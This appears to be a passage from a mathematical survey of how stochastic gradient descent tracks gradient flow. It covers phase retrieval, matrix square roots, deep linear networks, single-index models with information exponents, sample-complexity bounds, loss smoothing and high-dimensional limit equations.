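Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering a vector from its squared projections. The name comes from imaging, where detectors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. In the standard model, the hidden vector θ\* has length one, the inputs x are Gaussian, and the outputs are y = (θ\*·x)². This is the single-index model with link function t², except that the learner's θ may have any length.

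Let a = (θ·θ\*)² be the squared component of θ along the hidden direction, and let b = ‖θ‖² − a be the squared length of the rest. A quarter of the mean squared error (the factor only changes the unit of time) is

L = b + ¾(a + b − 1)²,

and the flow reduces to two equations:

da/dt = 6a(1 − a − b), db/dt = 2b(1 − 3a − 3b).

The ratio a/b therefore grows exactly as exp(4t). If θ starts perpendicular to θ\*, a stays at zero and the flow converges to a saddle with b = 1/3 and a loss of 2/3, unless θ starts at zero, in which case it stays there. From every other start, the flow converges to θ\* or −θ\*, which fit the data equally well.

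Kale and colleagues solve these equations, and from the solution derive the bound

L(θ(t)) ≤ L(θ₀)·exp(−t + 1/(θ₀·θ\*)²).

From a random start of length one, (θ₀·θ\*)² is about 1/d, so the exponent is about d − t. For d = 10,000, the bound is no better than the initial loss until t = 10,000. In the exact solution, b first drops to about 1/3, then the loss stays near 2/3 while a grows, and a reaches ½ at t ≈ ¼ln(3d), which is about 2.6 for this d. The bound therefore gives a convergence time of order d, when the flow takes a time of order log d.

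Integrating this loose bound over time gives a loose potential, Φ = L·(1 + 1/a), which is about 10,000 at a random start in this example. The curvature bound is ρ(Φ) = 300Φ³ + 100. With these constants, gradient descent needs on the order of d⁸/ε steps to reach a loss of ε, and SGD needs on the order of d¹⁰/ε². The theorem proves a 1/√T rate from a fixed start, but its bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of the sample size in high dimension.

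The bound on the rate causes most of the problem. Integrating the exact loss along the flow instead gives a potential of only about 1.7 at the same start, and it grows like (ln d)/6. Its curvature along θ\* is still about d/3 there, which forces small steps, but no factor near d⁸ appears. Both potentials are infinite where θ is perpendicular to θ\*, so a proof based on either has to keep SGD away from that set, even though crossing it would be harmless.

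Kale and colleagues state that the gradient on one fresh sample satisfies the noise condition with a function χ bounded by a universal constant. This is doubtful, because the squared noise is of order d, as in other single-index models, while the loss is of order one. The squared noise also has a heavier tail than exp(−s) allows for any χ, because the factor that multiplies x in the gradient is a cubic polynomial in Gaussian variables. The SGD theorem for phase retrieval therefore holds for gradient estimates with lighter tails. Extending it to online SGD on Gaussian samples would require clipping the gradients or proving a version with a weaker noise condition.

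### The matrix square root

The second application is to find a symmetric matrix W whose square is a given positive definite matrix M. The loss is

L(W) = ‖M − W²‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of M − W². For a single number it is (μ − w²)², with minima at ±√μ and a critical point at zero, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is μ².

If W is positive definite, the loss satisfies ‖∇L(W)‖² ≥ 16s·L(W), where s is the smallest eigenvalue of W². This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with a λ that depends on W and goes to zero as W approaches a singular matrix. Getting a convergence rate therefore requires showing that the flow stays away from singular matrices. An earlier result on gradient descent by Jain and colleagues carries over to the flow and shows that s never falls below the smaller of its initial value and one hundredth of the smallest eigenvalue of M. The flow therefore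 converges exponentially from any positive definite start that isn't too close to singular.

Since this rate holds only for some starting points, Kale and colleagues divide the loss by a smoothed indicator function that equals one for well-behaved starting points and falls to zero as W gets close to singular. The resulting potential is finite only where the flow provably converges. SGD then reaches a loss of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that depends on the starting point. In this example, SGD uses the exact gradient plus random noise, so T counts steps, not data samples.

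The guaranteed rate is slow. The theorem uses a λ of 1/100 of the smallest eigenvalue of M, but near the solution the inequality holds with λ close to 16 times that eigenvalue, which is 1,600 times larger. The theorem's condition on the initial W is also too weak, because it constrains only the eigenvalues of W², and W must also be positive definite. For example, suppose M has ones on the diagonal and ½ off it, and W is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. Then W² is the identity, which satisfies the condition, but the gradient is zero and the loss is ½, so the flow never moves.

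### Deep linear networks and the distance between paths

The older approach, which bounds the distance between the two paths, gives a better result than the general bound if it accounts for the sign of the curvature. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) does this using a classical theorem on the error of Euler's method. Only negative curvature lets errors grow, so the rate in the exponent is m instead of the largest curvature β, where −m is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian near the flow's path. To stay within a fixed distance of the flow up to time t, gradient descent can use a constant step size if the loss is strongly convex and a step size of order 1/t if it is only convex. If m is positive, the guarantee requires a step size of order exp(−mt), and the paper gives an example where no larger step size works.

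Exponential growth of errors matters little if the negative curvature is brief. In phase retrieval, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the saddle is −2, and the flow leaves the saddle after a time of about ¼ln(3d). Errors therefore grow by a factor of roughly √(3d), or about 170 for d = 10,000. For gradient descent without noise, bounding error growth this way gives a far better guarantee on phase retrieval than the potential above.

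Elkabetz and Cohen apply their theorem to deep linear networks, which multiply the input x by N weight matrices to compute W_N⋯W₁x. Such a network can only represent linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the weights, because the matrices multiply each other. They show that when the flow starts near zero, the loss has much less negative curvature along its path than at arbitrary points in parameter space, especially towards the end of training. They then convert a convergence proof for the flow into one for gradient descent. It shows that gradient descent reaches a global minimum of the training loss from almost every random start near zero, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the inputs have been whitened, so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In experiments with simple networks, reducing the step size often changed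 the path only slightly.

That result is for training without gradient noise. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (October 2026) proved convergence for SGD in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*. The main obstacle is that the gradient of a deep linear network grows faster than linearly in the weights, so a few unlucky steps could make the weights diverge. They add a penalty on the size of the weights that grows at least as fast as the loss, and show that with suitable shrinking steps the weights then stay bounded with probability one. This lets them use a result from stochastic approximation that compares SGD with a restarted flow and shows that the gap between them over any fixed stretch of flow time tends to zero as training goes on.

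It follows that SGD converges to the set of critical points of the penalised loss, which could include saddles. The theorem gives no rate, and it concerns mini-batches from a fixed training set, so the flow is that of the empirical loss. Without the penalty, the convergence of SGD on these networks is still an open problem. The theorem of Kale and colleagues would give a rate and a global minimum, but applying it requires finding a suitable potential and checking the noise condition.

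### Benign landscapes that are hard to descend

All these transfer results need a flow that converges. If the flow gets stuck in a local minimum, adding random noise can help the process escape. Chen, Sekhari and Sridharan (2024), in *Langevin Dynamics*, extend the potential method to SGD with extra Gaussian noise added at every step. They prove that, under mild regularity conditions, if the continuous-time version of this process brings the expected loss close to its minimum, the discrete version does too, reaching accuracy ε in on the order of 1/ε² steps. The extra noise must be weak when the dimension d is high. For L = ‖θ‖², the process settles at an average loss proportional to d times the noise variance per unit of time, so that variance must be of order ε/d.

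Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that a population loss without bad local minima isn't necessarily easy to descend. They study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs step by step up a tree, using maps that are linear in each argument separately. Deep linear networks are the special case in which the tree is a chain. They prove that, for every target such a network can represent exactly, a local minimum of the population loss is global if its parameters have the smallest norm among all those that compute the same function. The flow preserves this minimum-norm property, so a flow that starts with it can't end in a bad local minimum.

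These networks can represent all parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of bits in some subset of the input are 1. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that no algorithm can efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset from limited-precision averages over the data distribution. Population gradients are such averages, so gradient descent can't learn all parities in polynomially many steps, even though no parity creates a bad local minimum of minimum norm.

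Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from very flat saddles. For the parity of all n input bits, they examine the critical point where every weight equals ½. At a small distance u from this point, the loss can be lower by at most a constant times u^(n/2+1). For example, the one-dimensional loss −u^17 corresponds to n = 32. Its flow obeys du/dt = 17u^16 and takes a time of about 4 trillion to escape from u = 0.1. At an ordinary saddle, with loss −u², the flow would go from u = 0.1 to u = 1 in a time of 1.2.

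They don't prove that training from a random start comes close to this saddle, so the link between flat saddles and the hardness of parities remains a conjecture. If the flow does meet such a saddle, the theorem of Kale and colleagues helps little, because the potential obtained by integrating the actual loss is at least the height of the plateau times the time spent on it. An extremely long plateau therefore makes the bound on the number of SGD steps extremely large too.

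## Finding one hidden direction from fresh samples

In a single-index model, we can calculate how long the plateau near a random start lasts and how many samples SGD needs to cross it. The learner is one neuron, g(θ·x), where θ has length one. The labels are y = g(θ\*·x) with the same link function g, so only the direction θ\* is unknown.

### The overlap equation

Write the Hermite expansion of the link function as g = Σ cⱼhⱼ, with cⱼ in place of the earlier αⱼ. The formula for the loss rests on the identity for the mean of hⱼ(θ·x)·hₖ(θ\*·x), which one can prove with the generating function

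exp(st − s²/2) = Σ sʲhⱼ(t)/√(j!).

The numbers u = θ·x and v = θ\*·x are standard Gaussians with correlation m, so the product exp(su − s²/2)·exp(rv − r²/2) has mean exp(srm). The expansion of exp(srm) contains only terms with equal powers of s and r, and comparing coefficients gives the identity.

Half the mean squared error is ½E[g(u)²] + ½E[g(v)²] − E[g(u)g(v)]. Each of the first two terms equals ½Σcⱼ², and the identity turns the third into Σcⱼ²mʲ. Hence

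L = Σ cⱼ²(1 − mʲ),

and the flow on the unit sphere reduces to

dm/dt = (1 − m²) Σ j cⱼ² m^(j−1).

When m > 0, no term in the sum is negative, so the flow reaches θ\* from every positive overlap unless g is constant. It may not reach θ\* from a negative overlap. If g = h₃, the equation is dm/dt = 3m²(1 − m²), and an overlap that starts at m = −0.01 rises towards zero but never crosses it. If g = h₂, the flow reaches −θ\* from a negative overlap, as it does for t².

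### Escape times

Near m = 0 the term whose degree is the information exponent k dominates, and

dm/dt ≈ k cₖ² m^(k−1).

A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d, and we can take it to be positive. For k = 1 the overlap grows at the constant speed c₁², so escape takes a constant time. For k = 2 it grows exponentially at rate 2c₂² and reaches order one after a time of about ln(d)/(4c₂²). For k ≥ 3, separating the variables gives

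m(0)^(−(k−2)) − m(t)^(−(k−2)) = k(k − 2)cₖ²t.

Once m is of order one, the second term on the left is negligible, so the escape time is about d^((k−2)/2)/(k(k − 2)cₖ²).

Take d = 10,000, m(0) = 0.01 and g = hₖ, so that cₖ = 1. Solving the full equation, including the factor 1 − m², gives these flow times:

| k | from m = 0.01 to 0.5 | from m = 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 1.25 |
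| 3 | 32.8 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1,251 | 1.00 |

For k = 3 the solution is 3t = 1/m(0) − 1/m plus a difference of inverse hyperbolic tangents that stays below 3. Nearly all of the escape time comes from 1/m(0) = 100. For k = 4 the corresponding term is 1/(2m(0)²) = 5,000, and dividing it by 4 gives the approximate escape time. Doubling the overlap from 0.01 to 0.02 takes half of the escape time for k = 3 and three quarters of it for k = 4. In a million dimensions the escape times would be about 333 for k = 3 and 125,000 for k = 4.

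These scalings assume that the coefficients stay fixed as d grows. The function g(t) = sin(√d·t) has information exponent 1, but its first coefficient is √d·exp(−d/2). At d = 100 and m = 0.1, the overlap equation gives a speed of about 4 × 10⁻³⁸. For such targets, *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* proves that ordinary SGD on a two-layer network makes almost no progress within exp(d^(1/3)) steps.

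### From flow time to samples

A flow time of 33 sounds short, but gradient noise forces SGD to take small steps. Let s² be the variance of a single-sample gradient along θ\*, which does not grow with d. Over a search of flow time T, the accumulated noise in the overlap is about s√(ηT). If this is to stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, the step size η and the number of samples n = T/η must satisfy

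η ≤ 1/(s²dT) and n ≥ s²dT².

A longer escape time T increases the number of samples n because SGD needs more steps of a given size and the steps must also be smaller. When T is of order d^((k−2)/2), the step size must be of order d^(−k/2) and n of order d^(k−1). *On Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Bietti, Bruna and Pillaud-Vivien, 2023) gives the same two scalings for the flow and for SGD.

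For noiseless labels, averaging over independent u and v gives the constant s² = 114 when g = h₃ and 888 when g = h₄. At d = 10,000, the estimate is about 1.2 billion samples for k = 3, with η ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸, and about 14 trillion for k = 4. A simulation by Ben Arous and colleagues suggests that the estimate has the right order of magnitude. They ran SGD on t³ − 3t, which is h₃ up to a constant factor, with d = 3,000 and 90 million samples. SGD used almost all of the samples to reach a sizeable overlap, and the formula gives 108 million.

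When k = 2, SGD needs slightly fewer samples than the formula gives, because noise that arrives late in the search has less time to grow than the initial overlap does. If the overlap grows as exp(at), the total noise variance after dividing out this growth is ηs²/(2a) instead of ηs²T. A step size of order 1/d is then small enough, so SGD needs on the order of d log d samples instead of d(log d)².

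Keeping θ at unit length leads to the same limit on the step size. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give the calculation, which leaves out constants. A step has a random part of length about η√d, nearly perpendicular to θ, and rescaling afterwards multiplies the overlap by about 1 − η²d/2. The expected change in the overlap is therefore

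ηm^(k−1) − ½η²dm.

This is positive only if η < 2m^(k−2)/d, which is again of order d^(−k/2) at m = 1/√d. The best step size is half this limit. At that size the rescaling cancels half of the gain, much as gradient noise does in linear regression at its most efficient step size. The overlap then grows by m^(2k−3)/(2d) per sample, and for k ≥ 3 integrating from m = 1/√d gives a total of order d^(k−1) samples.

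The best step size grows with the overlap, so increasing it along the way speeds up the search. The number of samples needed still scales as the same power of d, because the first doubling of the overlap already takes on the order of d^(k−1) samples.

### Upper and lower bounds

Ben Arous and colleagues turned these estimates into theorems. Their version of online SGD rescales θ to unit length after each step. They assume that the population loss is a function φ(m) that strictly decreases between m = 0 and m = 1, so the flow succeeds from every positive overlap. They also assume that the gradient noise has bounded variance along θ\* and a total length of order √d, with slightly more than four finite moments. The loss on individual samples need not be convex or have bounded curvature.

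Started at random on the half of the sphere where m > 0, SGD achieves strong recovery if the number of samples n grows faster than

- d for k = 1,
- d(log d)² for k = 2, and
- d^(k−1)(log d)² for k ≥ 3.

The step size must be well below 1/√(nd), which keeps the accumulated noise η√n below 1/√d, but large enough for n steps to complete the search. If n grows more slowly than d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, or d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, the largest overlap during the run tends to zero. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ only by logarithms. For k = 2, Ben Arous and colleagues expect the lower bound to be tight, and *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) also gives d log d as the number of samples online SGD needs.

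Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, separate the two factors in the bound. For k ≥ 2 and any step size η up to about d^(−k/2), they prove that, again up to logarithms, d^((k−2)/2)/η steps are necessary and sufficient to reach an overlap of nearly constant size. The numerator is the escape time of the flow.

The lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues covers only step sizes up to order 1/√(nd), so it leaves open whether larger steps could help when k ≥ 3. For steps of order 1/d, their argument rules out success only for runs of up to about d^(k/2) samples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* closes much of this gap. It studies ordinary SGD, without the rescaling to unit length, at step sizes up to about 1/√d, and finds that weak recovery still needs about d^(k−1) samples for k ≥ 2 and about d for k =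 1.

The proof relies on every gradient being a number times the input. After n steps the weights are the initial weights minus η Σ aᵢxᵢ, where aᵢ is the number for the i-th sample. If the aᵢ were constants, this sum would be a random walk with no preferred direction, and its overlap with any fixed vector would stay near 1/√d however large the steps were. The aᵢ actually depend on the data, and most of the proof shows that this dependence has little effect as long as the population gradient is weak. The theorem requires a bounded target and an activation function with bounded slope. It also uses the correlation loss, 1 minus the product of label and prediction, instead of the squared error.

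### Which problems have a high exponent

Small changes to a link function can change the exponent. The function t³ has exponent 1, as t does, but subtracting 3t from it raises the exponent to 3. Ben Arous and colleagues also compute exponents for problems other than regression with a known link function. Maximum likelihood estimation in a generalised linear model with an increasing, invertible link function, such as logistic regression, always has exponent 1. Locating the centres of a two-component Gaussian mixture, when the centres are symmetric about the origin, has exponent 2 if the components are equally common and 1 otherwise. Tensor PCA, the problem of recovering a vector from noisy copies of its p-th tensor power, has exponent p.

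If the learner's activation differs from the link function, products of the two functions' coefficients replace the squares cⱼ² in the overlap equation, and some of these products can be negative. For example, if the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, the exponent is 2 and SGD leaves the plateau in the usual time for that exponent. But the flow stops at m = 1/√2, the minimum of the loss, and SGD then stays near that overlap for a number of steps polynomial in d. If the lowest-order nonzero product is negative, the flow returns to m = 0 and SGD does not achieve even weak recovery in polynomial time.

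### The search phase and the descent phase

In the search phase, which ends with weak recovery, the gap between SGD's overlap and the flow's can be as large as the overlap itself. In simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues, four runs from random starts left the plateau at visibly different times. Their proof therefore bounds the growth of SGD's overlap from below instead of comparing its path with the flow's. It shows that the overlap grows at least as fast as it would under a constant fraction of the population gradient, so the flow still predicts the order of magnitude of the search time.

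Suppose SGD and gradient descent on the population loss start from the same overlap, above a fixed positive constant. If η√n is much smaller than 1/√d, the largest gap between their overlaps tends to zero. In runs of 1.5 million samples with d = 3,000 and a starting overlap of m = 0.5, SGD stayed close to the predicted curve and converged for both t² and t³ − 3t. The information exponent hardly matters once the overlap is this large, as the second column of flow times in the table also shows. For k = 1 there is no plateau, and the flow approximates SGD well from the start.

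For k ≥ 2, the fraction of samples used in the search tends to one as d grows. At a constant step size, this equals the fraction of flow time taken by the search. In the table, reaching m = 0.5 takes 97% of the time needed to reach m = 0.99 for k = 3, and more than 99.9% for k = 4. For k = 2 it takes only 62%, because log d is still small at d = 10,000.

According to Ben Arous and colleagues, the descent takes order d samples. For k ≥ 3, this requires raising the step size to order 1/d after the search, and at that size the noise can start to alter the limiting equation. If the step size stays as it was during the search, the descent takes about d^(k/2) samples, which is still a vanishing fraction of d^(k−1).

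### Smoothing the loss

The d^(k−1) sample requirement comes from the weak signal near m = 0. Damian and colleagues strengthen that signal relative to the noise, without better data, by smoothing the loss. They replace the loss at θ with its average over the points (θ + λz)/‖θ + λz‖, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to θ and λ sets the amount of smoothing. SGD then uses the gradient of this averaged loss on each fresh sample.

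For k = 3 the effect is easy to calculate. When λ is large, such a point has overlap of about (m + λζ)/λ, where ζ = z·θ\* has mean zero and variance of about 1/d. The loss depends on the mean of the cube, which is

(m³ + 3mλ²/d)/λ³.

Smoothing adds a term linear in m, so the gradient no longer vanishes as m approaches zero. With d = 10,000, m = 0.01 and λ = 10, the derivative with respect to m falls from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The signal becomes ten times weaker, but the gradient noise shrinks by a factor of about λ³ = 1,000, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves a hundredfold.

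Damian and colleagues prove for k ≥ 3 that smoothed SGD completes the search with about d^(k−1)/λ^(2k−4) samples, for λ up to d^(1/4). At the largest allowed λ, this is d^(k/2) samples. With d = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, raising λ from 1 to 10 reduces the number of samples from 10⁸ to 10⁶ for k = 3 and from 10¹² to 10⁸ for k = 4. After the search, turning off the smoothing and decaying the step size brings the loss down to ε with a further d/ε samples. In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and dimensions from 256 to 8,192, the number of samples needed to reach m² = 0.5 grew roughly as d^(k/2).

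Smoothing reduces the number of samples SGD needs because it allows larger steps, even though it slows the population flow. With k = 3 and λ = d^(1/4), escape takes a flow time of order d on the smoothed loss, compared with √d on the original loss. But SGD can take steps of order d^(−1/2) instead of d^(−3/2), so it needs d^(3/2) samples instead of d².

Smoothing had already worked for tensor PCA, where plain gradient descent needs a signal corresponding to d^(k−1) samples and the best known efficient algorithms need d^(k/2). Damian and colleagues conjecture that the noise of minibatch SGD on a fixed training set could have a similar smoothing effect, so that SGD with a well-chosen step size and batch size would need only d^(k/2) samples without explicit averaging. The lower bound for ordinary SGD rules this out when each step uses one fresh sample and the step size is at most about 1/√d,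 but it does not apply when SGD reuses data.

### Using the label nonlinearly

The rate d^(k/2) is the best possible for algorithms that use the labels only through averages of y times a function of x, at least by the usual heuristic that n samples determine such an average to within 1/√n. Algorithms that also use nonlinear functions of y can succeed with fewer samples. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a 2020 method by Chen and Meka that transforms the labels first and needs only about d samples for polynomial link functions. Taking two gradient steps on the same sample can have a similar effect.

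Tsiolis and colleagues obtain this effect with fresh samples by taking a large step on a second layer. They give the neuron an output weight a, initially 1. For each sample, the algorithm first computes an updated weight a + ηy·g(θ·x) and then uses it in the gradient for θ, which adds a term proportional to ηy². For g = h₃, y² has information exponent 2, so the added term carries a stronger signal near m = 0 than the original one. If η is below about d^(−1/2), the added term is too small to matter and learning takes about d² samples. Above that threshold, the number of samples needed falls as d/η², reaching about d, up to logarithms, when η is nearly constant in d. In this case, a larger step lets SGD learn from fewer samples than the small-step analysis predicts.

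### Inputs with unequal variances

All these results assume that the inputs have equal variance in every direction. Without this symmetry, the population flow itself can fail. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs whose variance along one direction is 1 + κ times the variance along the others. Even if that direction is θ\*, which one would expect to help, the flow on the unit sphere can stay at an overlap of order 1/√d forever. The paper proves this for a ReLU neuron, a link function with exponent k > 2, and κ between a constant and order d^((k−2)/(k−1)).

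The reason is the term ½E[g(θ·x)²] in the squared error, where g is now the ReLU. With equal variances, this term is the same for all unit vectors, so it doesn't affect training. With a spike along θ\*, the neuron's output grows as θ turns towards θ\*, and so does the term. Near m = 0, this pushes θ away from θ\* more strongly than the correlation with the labels pulls it in.

Dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does, removes this obstacle. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues then show that if the spike is large enough and well enough aligned, the number of samples required does not depend on the information exponent. For gradient flow on a fixed training set, slightly more than d³ samples are enough, or slightly more than d if one also rescales the gradient by the inverse covariance.

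Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, show that ordinary online SGD can benefit from the spike without using the covariance. Their bound replaces d with an effective dimension D, the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance along θ\*. For k ≥ 3, weak recovery takes slightly more than D/m₀^(2(k−2)) samples, where m₀ is the initial overlap weighted by the covariance. When the variances are equal, D = d and m₀ ≈ 1/√d, so the bound is again d^(k−1). If d = 10,000 and the variance along θ\* is 100 times larger than elsewhere, D is about 101 and m₀ about 0.1, so for k = 3 the bound falls from 10⁸ to about 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. This result isn't entirely comparable with the stuck flow, because this SGD minimises the correlation loss, which has no squared-output term to push θ away.

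Unequal variances can also reverse which takes longer, search or descent. In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) analyse the population flow for phase retrieval when the i-th input has variance proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1. The loss still depends on two numbers, the variance of θ·x and the covariance of θ·x with θ\*·x. But their rates of change involve similar quantities weighted by the squared variances, whose rates of change involve the cubes, and so on, so the two equations of the symmetric case become an infinite chain.

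The flow still escapes the plateau in a time of at most order log d, and it escapes faster for larger a. It then takes a time of order ε^(−2a/(a−1))·log(1/ε) to bring the two numbers within ε of their final values, compared with order log(1/ε) when the variances are equal. For a = 2 and ε = 0.1, the extra factor is 10,000. The error in θ itself falls appreciably only after that, as the flow slowly learns the directions with little variance. With such inputs, most of the flow time comes after the escape, although the exponent is still 2.

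## Small networks with step size proportional to one over the dimension

In linear regression with η = c/d, SGD's error curve differs from the flow's no matter how large d is. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) proves that the same step size also changes the limiting equations of nonlinear models, including small neural networks.

### Drift, correction and diffusion

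The change comes from the random part of each step, which increases the length of θ. In a single-index model, this part has length about η√d, so each step adds about η²d to ‖θ‖². One unit of flow time takes 1/η steps, which together add about ηd. This total vanishes as d grows if η shrinks faster than 1/d, but stays of order c if η = c/d.

For any summary statistic u(θ), such as an overlap or a squared length, the change per step follows from the same Taylor expansion as for the potential of Kale and colleagues. Let V be the covariance matrix of the gradient noise. In flow time, the limiting equation is then

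du = (−f + g)dt + √Σ dB,

where B is Brownian motion (the continuous version of a random walk) and the three coefficients are the limits of

- ∇u·∇L for the drift f, which is the same as for the flow,
- ½η·tr(V∇²u) for the correction g, and
- η·∇uᵀV∇u for the diffusion Σ.

The overlap m = θ·θ\* is linear in θ, so its correction is zero. For ‖θ‖², the correction is η times the total variance of the gradient noise, which is of order ηd. Both statistics have diffusion of order η, because only the noise along a single direction contributes. At η = c/d, the diffusion vanishes as d grows but the correction to ‖θ‖² remains, so the limit is a deterministic ordinary differential equation that differs from the flow's by this correction. When η is much smaller than 1/d, the correction vanishes too and the statistics follow the flow.

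The theorem requires the chosen statistics to be closed, meaning that, in the limit, both the diffusion and the sum of the drift and the correction at θ depend on θ only through the values of the statistics. With unequal input variances, the two usual statistics for phase retrieval are not closed, which is why Braun, Loureiro and colleagues found an infinite chain of equations. The theorem also limits how sharply the statistics may curve and requires gradient noise of length at most order 1/√η. For noise of length √d, this allows step sizes up to order 1/d.

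A simple example is the problem of recovering a unit vector θ\* from noisy matrices λθ\*θ\*ᵀ + W, where the entries of W are independent standard Gaussians. The loss is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the sample and θθᵀ. Let r² = ‖θ‖² − m² be the squared length of the part of θ perpendicular to θ\*. Then

dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r²), dr²/dt = −8(m² + r²)(r² − c).

Under the flow, where c = 0, r² tends to zero, so θ aligns with θ\* for every λ > 0. Under SGD, θ keeps a random component perpendicular to θ\*, with squared length c. The overlap m can remain non-zero only if λ > c, in which case m² tends to λ − c.

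With third-order tensors instead of matrices, the correction creates a barrier. For λ = 4, c = 1 and r² at its limit of 1, an overlap that starts below 0.30 falls to zero, while one that starts above 0.30 tends to 1. The barrier moves towards zero as c does, so with smaller step sizes SGD can succeed from starting points where it fails at c = 1.

### Phase retrieval

Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, applies the theorem to a neuron g(θ·x) whose weight vector can have any length. For phase retrieval, the loss is (y − (θ·x)²)², four times the loss in the earlier flow equations, so the flow here runs four times as fast. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise. At m = 0 the radius obeys

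dr²/dt = 8r²[1 − 3r² + 2c(15r⁴ − 6r² + 3 + σ²)].

Without the term in c, r² tends to 1/3, the saddle of the population loss. The term in c is always positive, so gradient noise increases the radius, more strongly when the radius is large. With c = 0.05 and no label noise, the right-hand side is zero at r² = 0.44 and at r² = 1.96. The smaller value is stable. If r² exceeds 1.96, it grows to infinity in finite time.

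As c increases, the two values approach each other, and they merge at

c_crit = (√(5(8 + 3σ²)) − 2) / (4(12 + 5σ²)).

No stable radius exists when the step size times the dimension exceeds a threshold, which is 0.090 without label noise, 0.080 for σ² = 1 and 0.048 for σ² = 10. In dimension 10,000, noiseless phase retrieval therefore requires a step size below 9 × 10⁻⁶, although the flow is bounded.

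The practical limit is slightly lower. A random start of length one has r² ≈ 1. Without label noise, this lies inside the barrier only if c < 1/12 ≈ 0.083. Linearising the full equations at θ\* gives the same limit for the stability of the solution.

### Fluctuations near zero overlap

The overlap m at a random start tends to zero as d grows. If the information exponent is at least two, m = 0 is a fixed point of the limiting equation, so the equation keeps the overlap at zero forever, even for problems that SGD solves. To see recovery begin, one has to follow the rescaled overlap m̃ = √d·m. Rescaling multiplies the diffusion by d, so the diffusion no longer vanishes.

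For phase retrieval at the stable radius, Rangriz finds

dm̃ = 12(1 − r²)m̃ dt + 4r√(c(15r⁴ − 18r² + 15 + σ²)) dB.

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which has a force proportional to the current value and noise of constant strength. When r² < 1, the force pushes m̃ away from zero. With c = 0.05 and no label noise, m̃ grows like exp(6.7t), so the overlap reaches order one after about 1.5·d·ln d samples. This estimate applies the limit beyond the fixed flow time that the theorem covers. Ben Arous and colleagues expect that a proof for the matrix problem could join such limits over successively larger scales.

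With the exponential growth divided out, the starting value of m̃ has variance 0.44 in this example, and later noise adds 0.26. The noise therefore reverses the initial sign in about one run in five, and SGD then ends at the opposite solution from the flow. These reversals disappear as c tends to zero.

The force can also point towards zero, but only if σ² > 4 and the step size is in the narrow range 1/(12 + σ²) < c ≤ c_crit. For σ² = 10, this range is from 0.0455 to 0.0475. In general, when the information exponent is two, the direction of the force depends on the link function, the noise level and the step size.

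For exponent three or more, the process always pulls the overlap back to zero. Near m = 0, the limiting equations have the form

dr²/dt = −4γr² + 4cq, dm̃ = −2γm̃ dt + noise,

where γ and q depend on r, and q is positive because it measures gradient noise. At a stable radius, γ must equal cq/r², so it is positive and m̃ returns to zero. For g = hₖ, the formulas give long-run fluctuations in m with a standard deviation between r/√d and √(2k + 1)·r/√d. The overlap thus stays about as small as it was at the start.

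Rangriz connects this trapping with the polynomial number of samples that SGD needs for such link functions. For some link functions, however, the flow is trapped as well, because θ can change its length. If g = h₃, the population loss is

L = 1 + (15R⁶ − 18R⁴ + 9R²)/6 − 2m³, with R = ‖θ‖.

Near θ = 0 the term in R² dominates, so zero is a local minimum, and the flow from a typical random start shrinks θ to zero. For g = h₄, θ instead stops shrinking at r² ≈ 0.25, where γ = 0 and the pull on the overlap comes only from gradient noise. Fixing the length of θ, as in the earlier sample bounds, removes the trap for h₃.

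With the length fixed, noise no longer changes r², but rescaling θ after each step shrinks the overlap. Damian and colleagues used this effect to find the largest useful step size. In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) apply the flow with this correction to a simplified attention layer, the component of a language model that weighs the tokens of a text against each other. Their layer has one trainable vector, and the targets depend on the projection of each token onto one hidden direction. The layer's state reduces to the overlap with that direction and one overlap for the position of each token. They find the same sample bounds in terms of an information exponent for sequences. Giving the layer information about token positions can lower this exponent but never raise it. They assume the corrected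 equation holds, citing earlier results for simpler models.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

These equations, though written with Gaussian averages, also hold for many other input distributions. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, study inputs with independent coordinates whose means and variances match the Gaussian ones. They prove that the limiting differential equation at η = c/d is the same, provided that the initial weights and the hidden directions are spread over many coordinates. Then θ·x is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Most of the proof shows that SGD keeps the weights spread out for order d steps.

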